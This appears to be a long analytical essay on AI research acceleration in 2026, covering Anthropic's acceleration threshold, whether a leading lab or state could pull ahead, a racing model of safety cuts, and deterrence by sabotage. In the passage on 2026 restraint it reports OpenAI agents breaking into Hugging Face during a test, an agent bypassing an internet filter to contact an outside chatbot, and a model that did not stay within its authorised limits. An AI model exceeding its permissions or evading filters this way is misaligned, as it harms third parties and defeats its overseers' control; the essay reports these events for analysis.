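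In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one understated how fast progress had become. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

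In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, but not a sustained doubling. On 26 October, Anthropic filed a public prospectus for its share sale, which warned that the company might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards. An amended version on 2 November added that this had happened before, and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

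METR's assessment followed three days later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report and the policy, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Its system card said the model had not met the threshold of 2, "though this assessment is uncertain". The central estimate was 1.88, and when Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Mowshowitz argues that a company with those numbers can't confidently say it is below 2. He is right, but a central estimate below 2 also does little to show that Anthropic had passed the threshold.

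The next day, Anthropic declared in a second amendment to the prospectus that the threshold had been met. The policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling, and the company based its decision on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic could therefore say without contradiction that the company had met the threshold even though Mythos 5.2 had not.

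Acting on expectations makes sense, because benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But it also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the expected acceleration, and METR had to leave Anthropic's forecasts out of its public report. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

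Anthropic's policy does not require it to stop when it meets the threshold. The policy calls for a state it names "eyes on everything", in which Anthropic records critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models pursue unintended goals, and risk reports with external review. The policy recommends stricter industry-wide measures, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

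## Could a leading lab pull away from its rivals?

Faster research can widen a leading lab's advantage in capability even if its lead in time stays the same. Rivals may still reach each milestone three months after the leader, but three months of research will then produce much more progress than it used to. Whether the leader could use this gap to dominate others depends on how long the gap lasts and what the lab can do with it.

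### Months behind and progress behind

A lab's lead can be measured in time, as how long a rival needs to reach the leader's present level, or in capability, as how much better the leader's best system is today. If both labs improve at their normal pace, a rival three months behind in time is behind in capability by three months of normal progress. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so three months of progress is about 3.5 points. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out three months apart in 2025.

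Now suppose the leader automates its research and starts to move ten times faster. Its rival gets the same speed-up three months later, when it reaches the point where the leader's began. The rival is still three months behind on the calendar, but in those three months the leader has made thirty months of progress at the old pace. That capability gap would be 35 points on the index, roughly the distance from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

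Copying reduces the gap between labs. If the leader is progressing at ten times the old pace and a rival can reproduce each advance two months later, the rival lacks only the leader's last two months of work, which equals twenty months of progress at the old pace.

| What the rival does | Gap after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its normal pace | 30 | 57 | 111 |
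| Gets the same speed-up three months after the leader | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Copies each advance after two months | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The gaps are measured in months of progress at the old pace. If the rival copies the leader's advances, the maximum gap is the copying delay multiplied by the leader's pace. If the leader went from ten to twenty times the old pace and the copying delay stayed the same, the maximum gap would rise from twenty months to forty. To bring the gap back down to three months at the tenfold pace, the rival would have to copy each advance within about nine days.

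Assuming that the pace of progress jumps tenfold all at once exaggerates how far a leader would pull ahead. In the forecast by Chan and colleagues, the pace rises tenfold over 17 months. By the end, a rival three months behind on the same curve would trail by about 17 months of progress at the original pace, and the leader's software would be about 15 times as efficient as the rival's.

### What could widen a lead

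Labs use new models in their own research before they release them. If a private model doubles a lab's pace for four months, the lab gains four months of normal progress on rivals that have nothing similar. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, says AI companies also run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. A rival lab with its own data centres is at much less of a disadvantage than an ordinary user.

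Compute would become a bigger advantage as AI took over more of the research. Under Greenblatt's formula, a lab that doubles its compute but keeps the same research labour makes progress about 1.37 times as fast. Once AI systems do all the research, the extra compute can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, so doubling compute doubles the pace. A lab with three times its rival's compute would then progress three times as fast if both used the same algorithms.

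Revenue can pay for those chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that, as of spring 2026, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Anthropic's growth in the first quarter of 2026 would have multiplied its revenue by 81 if it had continued for a full year. Todd doubted that this could last, partly because there were not enough chips to serve so many customers. The price of renting compute had already risen 30 per cent in four months.

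When chips are scarce, better algorithms help a lab outbid its rivals for them. If the leader's software gets twice as much useful work out of each chip, the leader can afford to pay up to twice as much per chip. A short lead in software could therefore become a longer lead in compute.

A lab that keeps its best model private protects its lead by making it harder for rivals to study the model's answers and copy it, but it gives up sales revenue that could buy more chips. The choice gets harder when several labs have similar models, because customers can go to a competitor.

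### How rivals keep up

Knowing that an approach works saves a rival from testing approaches that don't. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. OpenAI's announcement included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power on each answer. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems.

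The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch AI scores R1 above o1-mini but below the full o1. According to Forethought, DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques.

Distillation is a more direct form of copying. A rival sends a stronger model many thousands of questions, collects its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model is an agent, the rival can also record the steps it takes to finish a task. The rival gets worked examples that would have been expensive to produce, but it still needs a capable model of its own and enough chips to train it. The rival also can't collect answers from a model that another lab keeps private.

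Staff who change jobs take knowledge with them, including what they learned from unpublished failed experiments. Spies and hackers can steal an algorithm or a finished model. A stolen model gives a rival the benefit of both the research and the training run, although the rival still needs chips to run it. The leading labs also buy chips from the same few suppliers, so a better chip usually reaches several of them at about the same time.

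Scores on Epoch AI's index suggest that these spillovers are large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5 had scored eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only about a seventh as much training compute, though its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Some of the reduction must also come from DeepSeek's own research rather than from spillovers.

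More compute has not guaranteed a lead either. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4 is more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. Labs differ in how well they use their chips, so a rival with better methods can overcome a considerable disadvantage in compute.

### The record since GPT-4

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Epoch AI found that these models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

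The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but labs often overtook their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1, which led for another 98, so the company held the lead for more than six months. Globaia, an undated dashboard built on Epoch's data, counts only changes between labs. It lists 12 between GPT-4 and a later date when the top score had reached 174, well above the 161 recorded in June 2026.

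Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change at the top, so some of the leads were too small to mean much. In June 2026, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively level. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference of about a week of progress at the frontier's average pace, and each score is uncertain by several points.

A lab can be much further ahead in one field. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared in April 2026. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists both models among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen, so Anthropic was not seven months ahead of OpenAI.

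Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own chips, show how fast capabilities spread beyond the richest labs. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. It put the lag at four months for the first months of 2026.

Later estimates of the lag for particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's own analysis of cyber tasks in July gave a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. These analyses use different tests, so they don't show that open models have started to fall behind again.

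| Evaluator | What it tested | Date | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Even the four-month figure may understate how far open models lag. Epoch AI also put the average gap in early 2026 at 8 index points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's average pace. The two measures can differ because progress comes in jumps. The AI newsletter Interconnects suggests that a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, doesn't quite represent the true frontier, and describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up". It predicts that they will stay close in coding, where there is plenty of public data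 and computers can check the results.

### Would rivals still keep up if research sped up?

Epoch's index dates models by their public release, so it can miss a private lead. Suppose two labs finish equally good models on the same day, but one releases its model after one month and the other after five. The index would show a four-month lead that doesn't exist. The lab that released later could even have a better model it hasn't released. If progress were ten times faster than normal, a three-month delay in release would hide as much progress as thirty months at the normal pace.

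Some kinds of copying would also become less effective. If the leader releases models late, rivals can distil only systems that it has already surpassed. A researcher who changes employer may need months to negotiate, move and rebuild what they know in an unfamiliar codebase. An automated lab could make years of normal progress in that time, so the knowledge might be out of date before the new employer can use it.

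A rival that learns of the leader's idea still needs the chips to use it. Suppose the leader trains a model on a new idea in one month. Its rival learns of the idea after two months and has a third as many chips, so the same training run takes three months. The rival's model is ready at five months, four months after the leader's. If progress is ten times faster than normal, that four-month gap equals forty months of progress at the normal pace, twice the gap that the two-month copying delay alone would cause.

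But rivals would have AI researchers too, which could read every publication, guess how a competitor's system works, and test the guesses in parallel. If copying and research both became ten times faster, the two-month delay would shrink to six days, which would leave the rival only two months behind at the old pace of progress. Copying would probably speed up by less than that, because it would be limited by training runs and access to chips. The outcome depends on whether the leader's research speeds up more than its rivals' ability to copy it.

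2026 is a weak test of this because the acceleration was still mild. At twice the normal pace, a two-month copying delay puts a rival four months of normal progress behind instead of two. A gap that small can be hard to distinguish from differences in release dates. OpenAI was also automating its own research at the same time, so nobody has yet seen a highly automated lab compete with labs that aren't.

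### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that one project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage". He defined this as a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Forethought).

Bostrom's argument depends on how long AI takes to rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Competing technology projects are typically months or years apart. If the rise takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably complete it before the next one begins. If it takes decades, several projects will be at similar stages throughout. If it takes months or about a year, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible. Rival AI labs now seem to be weeks or months apart, so to pull away, a leader would have to complete the rise very quickly or find a way to stop the others from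 following.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its holder a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. According to Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, Chan and colleagues warned in September 2026 that a small lead in AI could become a decisive advantage for a company or a state.

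A lead in AI would be decisive only if its holder could turn better software into physical power. An AI could design a new weapon in an afternoon, but someone would still have to obtain the materials, then build and test it. Meanwhile, other countries could copy the design or attack the factory. A state with nuclear-armed submarines could still threaten retaliation, unless the leader found a way to disable all of them at once. Other routes, such as hacking an opponent's command systems or persuading its officials, need less industry, but a failed attempt could start a war.

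Whoever holds the advantage also has to want to use it. Bostrom gives the example of the United States, which was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. It might have been able to impose its will on the world in those four years, but it didn't. He says human organisations hold back for reasons that include moral limits, fear of risk and internal disagreement. He expected an AI acting on its own aims to have fewer of these inhibitions.

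### The United States and China

A country can stay ahead even when none of its companies leads for long. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, although American labs have repeatedly overtaken one another. Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, in data up to about December 2025.

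Scores from mid-2026 suggest a similar gap. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2 on the index. Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly higher six months earlier. When Qwen3.7-Max was released, GPT-5.5 Pro led it by about 8 points, or seven months at the frontier's average pace. Many of the best open models are also Chinese, including DeepSeek's, Moonshot's Kimi series and Z.ai's GLM series. The open-model lag and the Chinese lag are therefore measured partly on the same models, so their agreement is not strong independent evidence.

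An American lead would become more valuable if research accelerated, because the same seven months would represent more progress. How long the lead lasted would depend heavily on chips. Chinese labs have followed with less training compute while people still did most of the research. If AI did the research, a chip shortage would also leave China with fewer researchers, since they would need chips to run. But the Chinese government could pool several companies' chips for one project, which no single Chinese lab can do. Espionage could also quickly erase an American lead in software. Aschenbrenner argues in his essays that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American labs greatly improve their security.

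The United States does not automatically share in an American company's lead, because the government and the company's rivals may have no access to its best model. The company is also subject to American law, and the government could restrict its research, requisition its systems or order it to share them, whereas no authority has comparable power over a country.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

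Forethought considers a way for a country to dominate without attacking anyone. If two economies each grow by 3 per cent a year, their relative sizes never change. But after AI can do both mental and physical work, output can pay for more AI systems and robots, which produce still more output. Growth might then speed up as an economy gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

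where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. Under this formula, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of world output, the rest of the world has 40 per cent, and neither side trades with or learns from the other. The formula, like the model of AI research with *r* above 1, reaches infinite output at a finite date, so only the earlier part of the curve is of interest. The leader's share of world output rises to 67 per cent halfway to that date, 86 per cent nine-tenths of the way there, and 98 per cent at 99 per cent of the way.

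The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, so if the other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce more than that. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and suggests that a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 per cent, though the comparison is loose because a share of 25 per cent can't rise eightfold.

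No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. In Forethought's illustration, a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output could still come out ahead if growth afterwards was fast enough. It could also separate its economy gradually, or use the threat of separation to negotiate trade on terms that preserve its lead.

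Forethought considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. During the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew faster than the United States partly by adopting technologies that already existed. A country trying to prevent others from catching up this way would have to stop its companies from selling many of their best products abroad. Yet most of the world's factories, machines and workers would be in other countries, and AI companies would compete to sell services there. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and the robots and much of the practical knowledge would then be in Germany.

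Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely scenario is an American-led bloc extending today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, which could be the most obvious response from a country that expected to become economically irrelevant.

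A temporary lead might become permanent if the leader took control of new resources. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could keep its advantage even after others had copied its technology. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a simulation study from the research organisation RAND, compares these forces more systematically by modelling a leading economy and a follower over 20 years. One parameter sets how quickly the technology gap shrinks or grows by itself. At its lowest value, imitation halves the gap in a little over two years, and at its highest, the gap doubles in about 17 months. For the highest value, Sytsma assumed that automated research makes the leader's software progress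 four times as fast, but that imitation cancels three quarters of the speed-up.

A gap can also grow when imitation is strong. Better AI leads more businesses to use it, and their use provides data that improve the AI. Suppose that, without this feedback, the gaps in technology and in use would each shrink by 20 per cent a year. In Sytsma's equations, the gaps grow if the product of the strengths of these two effects exceeds 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Strengths of 0.3 each would be enough, since their product is 0.09. A leader can also spend its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and earn more.

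The follower caught up in only about 20 per cent of the simulations. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 per cent of those cases involved a self-reinforcing technology gap. These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the number that governs the technology gap evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so more than 60 per cent of the simulations had a self-reinforcing gap by assumption. Lengthening the leader's head start from three months to two years hardly changed how often the follower caught up, but it made the extreme gaps more common.

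A single company would have a harder time outgrowing the world. Forethought thinks it would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by using an early lead to buy most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before another lab caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would need to double its capital about every month to exceed that amount, since nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion.

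Forethought initially estimated that physical capital might double about once a year soon after AI matched human abilities, which would be far too slow for a leader to pull away. It later added that faster doubling is more plausible if a software intelligence explosion comes first, but still thought a leader was unlikely to pull away. It is easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would help others catch up. But the company's government would have strong reasons to intervene, since factories on that scale could also produce weapons.

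## How does the prospect change the race between labs and states?

If the first lab to automate its research could stay ahead for good, coming second by a few months might be disastrous for a company or a country. That gives every lab a reason to cut safety work, even if all of them would rather go slower. A lab that delays a model for two months of extra testing is the only one to lose ground, while its rivals share the benefit of the lower risk.

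### A model of racing teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this problem into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

*c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and for a team with an *e* of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

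In an example with two teams, *e* and μ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff becomes 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The team gains from the cut, although it brings a 6 per cent risk of disaster. The other team's expected payoff drops to about 0.41, and it can recover part of the loss by cutting its own safety too.

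The cutting stops when a little more risk would cost a team as much as it gains from the better chance of winning. With *n* teams, that happens at

*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The two teams end up at 0.5. They face a 50 per cent chance of disaster and a payoff of 0.25 each, half of what they had when both were safe. Neither can do better by changing its own safety level while the other's stays the same.

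Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

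Less enmity always lowers the risk. A larger μ does too, because cutting corners helps less when the teams' abilities differ widely. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, each has only a one in five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak takes bigger risks to compensate. When all the capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of only Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.1 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.1. If the leader were any more cautious, the second team could overtake it by taking more risk than the leader does.

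More teams can lower the chance of disaster in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. In most other cases, Armstrong and colleagues think the most useful step would be to encourage teams to merge.

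### How far does the model fit real labs?

The model treats safety as a pure cost, but some safety work also makes a better product. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files or invents test results is both dangerous and hard to sell. Readers made a similar point in a thread about the paper on the forum LessWrong, listed under *AI arms race*, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

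The model also assumes a single race with one winner. Real labs release one AI system after another, and the lead among public systems has changed hands many times since 2024. A lab can learn from a rival's accident, and customers or courts can punish a careless lab. On the other hand, the model counts only disasters caused by the winner, although a reckless lab in third place could cause one too. It also assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. In reality, a lab whose leaders think the danger is tiny will skip precautions without any pressure from rivals.

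Labs have been more careful than the race model predicts. With public scores and hostile teams, the model predicts almost no precautions when the lead is close to zero, and the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively level in June 2026. Yet Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February and did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. In a statement reproduced on thezvi, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic probably lost a good part of a lead of several months by waiting. Some of the pressure in the race model is therefore missing or weaker in practice, at least for a delay of that length.

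The finding about information concerns what teams know about one another's *capability*, so it doesn't count against letting METR publish how fast Anthropic is moving. Armstrong and colleagues mention only briefly that teams could agree to leave the equilibrium. Any such agreement would depend on each team being able to check the others' precautions. Outside evaluators could report on those precautions without revealing how the models work.

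### "Closing the loop"

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, but this duty doesn't specify how fast the company should develop AI.

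Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the document plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety to make Anthropic sound like a normal business.

The prospectus describes almost the same trade-off as the race model. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't accept similar limits. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* includes another warning from the prospectus, that using AI to speed up research may make the models advance faster than the company can develop and test safety measures for them. Companies list such risks partly to protect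 themselves from lawsuits, so neither warning is an admission that these things have happened, but Anthropic considers both risks serious enough to tell investors.

Labs' finances make slowing down harder. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak, so a lab that stopped releasing models would soon have little that customers wanted at full price. It would still have to pay for computing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing. In the third quarter the company also spent $5 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing booked years ahead. Some of that computing probably served customers rather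 than research, but for both uses Anthropic paid extra to avoid waiting.

OpenAI has gone further by publicly setting a date. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company repeated its aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Publishing the date puts pressure on OpenAI's own staff and gives rivals a deadline to beat.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026, citing safety. He called even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", according to Saini and Wang in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. But in June OpenAI had filed confidentially to list its shares, and it was expected to do so by early 2027. Yeni Safak gives a commercial motive for the delay, saying that OpenAI wants to see how investors receive Anthropic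 first. Postponing the share sale is weak evidence that OpenAI is holding back its research.

### The moves towards restraint in 2026

In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause in AI development only if several well-resourced labs near the frontier, in several countries, stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). No one has come close to meeting this condition.

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, not an agreement. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, says the company then stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training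 of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. It promised to resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

These pauses stopped real work, but OpenAI chose when to start them and could decide when to end them. It could also pause and still stay in front. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest training run restarted.

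Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, urged labs to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", in a passage quoted by KSL. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that labs should pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

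An evaluator inside a lab can report that the lab is going too fast, but the two companies' promises don't oblige them to slow down when that happens.

On 29 September, President Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press's headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes it fairly. The accord does not limit the speed of AI development, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

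### October and November

The labs did not visibly slow down that autumn. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, which Saini and Wang see as a move to keep pace with GPT-6 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's October prospectus confirmed that it would let evaluators in but would not slow down alone. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Within a week, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and declared that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research, though meeting that threshold does not require it to stop.

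This doesn't prove the essay was insincere, because METR's data ended in October and most of the models it covered were already in development when Amodei wrote. A slowdown that began in September might not show up in benchmark scores until 2027. In an X post quoted by KSL, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that METR's review was separate from the evaluators promised in September and showed why such evaluators were a good idea.

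Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, made the case against Anthropic in a list that thezvi reproduces. The company was designing its own chips, had signed about $500 billion in computing deals, and was spending heavily on AI that speeds up AI research. It had dropped promises to slow down unilaterally if it couldn't show its models were safe. It had also circulated a draft federal bill that would override much of state AI law and, in Calvin's view, make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

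Amodei replied that the chips, the computing deals and the research spending were ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He then listed costly things it had done for safety, including filtering biology questions so strictly that competitors advertise their looser filters, refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, supporting state AI laws and chip export controls, and publishing detailed reports on risk. The list supports his claim that Anthropic pays for safety. But several of Calvin's complaints were about how fast the company builds its next model, and limits on who can use a finished model don't address those.

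### Can one lab slow down alone?

Amodei justifies staying at the front with a strategy he calls the "race to the top". A lab that shows how to build AI responsibly can raise standards across the industry, and he says it has far more influence when its models are among the best. If it stopped, its customers and some of its staff would go to competitors, which might be less careful. After the White House accord, Anthropic said more bluntly that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark on Calvin's list. The weakness of this argument is that it always gives a lab a reason to go faster if the lab believes it is more responsible than its rivals, as most labs do.

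The race model gives some support to both sides. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that binds itself in advance, but we can work out the result from their assumptions. Suppose one of the two hostile teams in the first example publicly commits to complete safety, and the other believes it. The second team now has an advantage, so taking large risks would endanger a likely success. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. At that level it wins two-thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to 12 per cent. The team that committed to safety also does better, with a payoff of 0.33 instead of 0.25.

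With five hostile teams, the same promise helps very little, because the other four are still competing with one another and race almost as hard as before. The chance of disaster falls only from 80 per cent to about 75 per cent, and the careful team hardly ever wins.

Whether restraint by one lab works therefore depends on how many serious rivals it has and whether they believe its promise. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close enough, with Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs behind them, that the five-team case seems more realistic. Labs could also easily break their promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its own.

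Restraint can be useful even if it doesn't change a rival's pace. Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected partners for months, which gave companies time to find and fix weaknesses in their software before models with similar hacking skills became widely available. Altman's quick promise to match the evaluators suggests that labs copy each other's safety measures when doing so takes little sacrifice. Nobody has kept up a measure that requires a large sacrifice for long enough to show whether rivals would copy it.

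### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments can force a lab to stop, but they also race each other. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *AI race* notes that a race between governments, unlike one between companies alone, could make the world less stable and a war between great powers more likely.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases a proposal on that danger. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI capable of dominating it. It would sabotage the project first, beginning with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, it could attack power supplies or even bomb the data centres. A state that expects this has little to gain from a bid for dominance, because a rival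 would stop the project before it succeeded.

They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think it already exists, because data centres are large and easy to damage. To make it more stable, they want states to say in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. In the race model, the threat makes winning worth less, so a team has no reason to cut corners to build something its rivals will destroy.

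The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold pointed out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state has to notice a bid for dominance before it can stop one. Satellites can detect a new data centre, but not an algorithm that makes an existing one ten times as useful. Anthropic told its investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards, and a foreign intelligence service would know much less. A state could miss a real bid, or mistakenly bomb a data centre that was training an ordinary commercial model.

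MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike first, on suspicion, at a country that may have nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND were sceptical for similar reasons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). And sabotage may only delay a lab. A lab that keeps copies of its model and code elsewhere can resume once it has chips again, and it would hide and harden its data centres after the first attack.

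A defender of MAIM can answer that a threat doesn't have to be certain to deter. A modest chance of losing chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars might make a government reconsider, and the arrangement doesn't require the two sides to trust each other. But this argument applies to slow, visible projects. If research could accelerate tenfold on existing chips within a year or two, the threat would be weakest in the case Hendrycks and colleagues designed it for.

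### The United States and China

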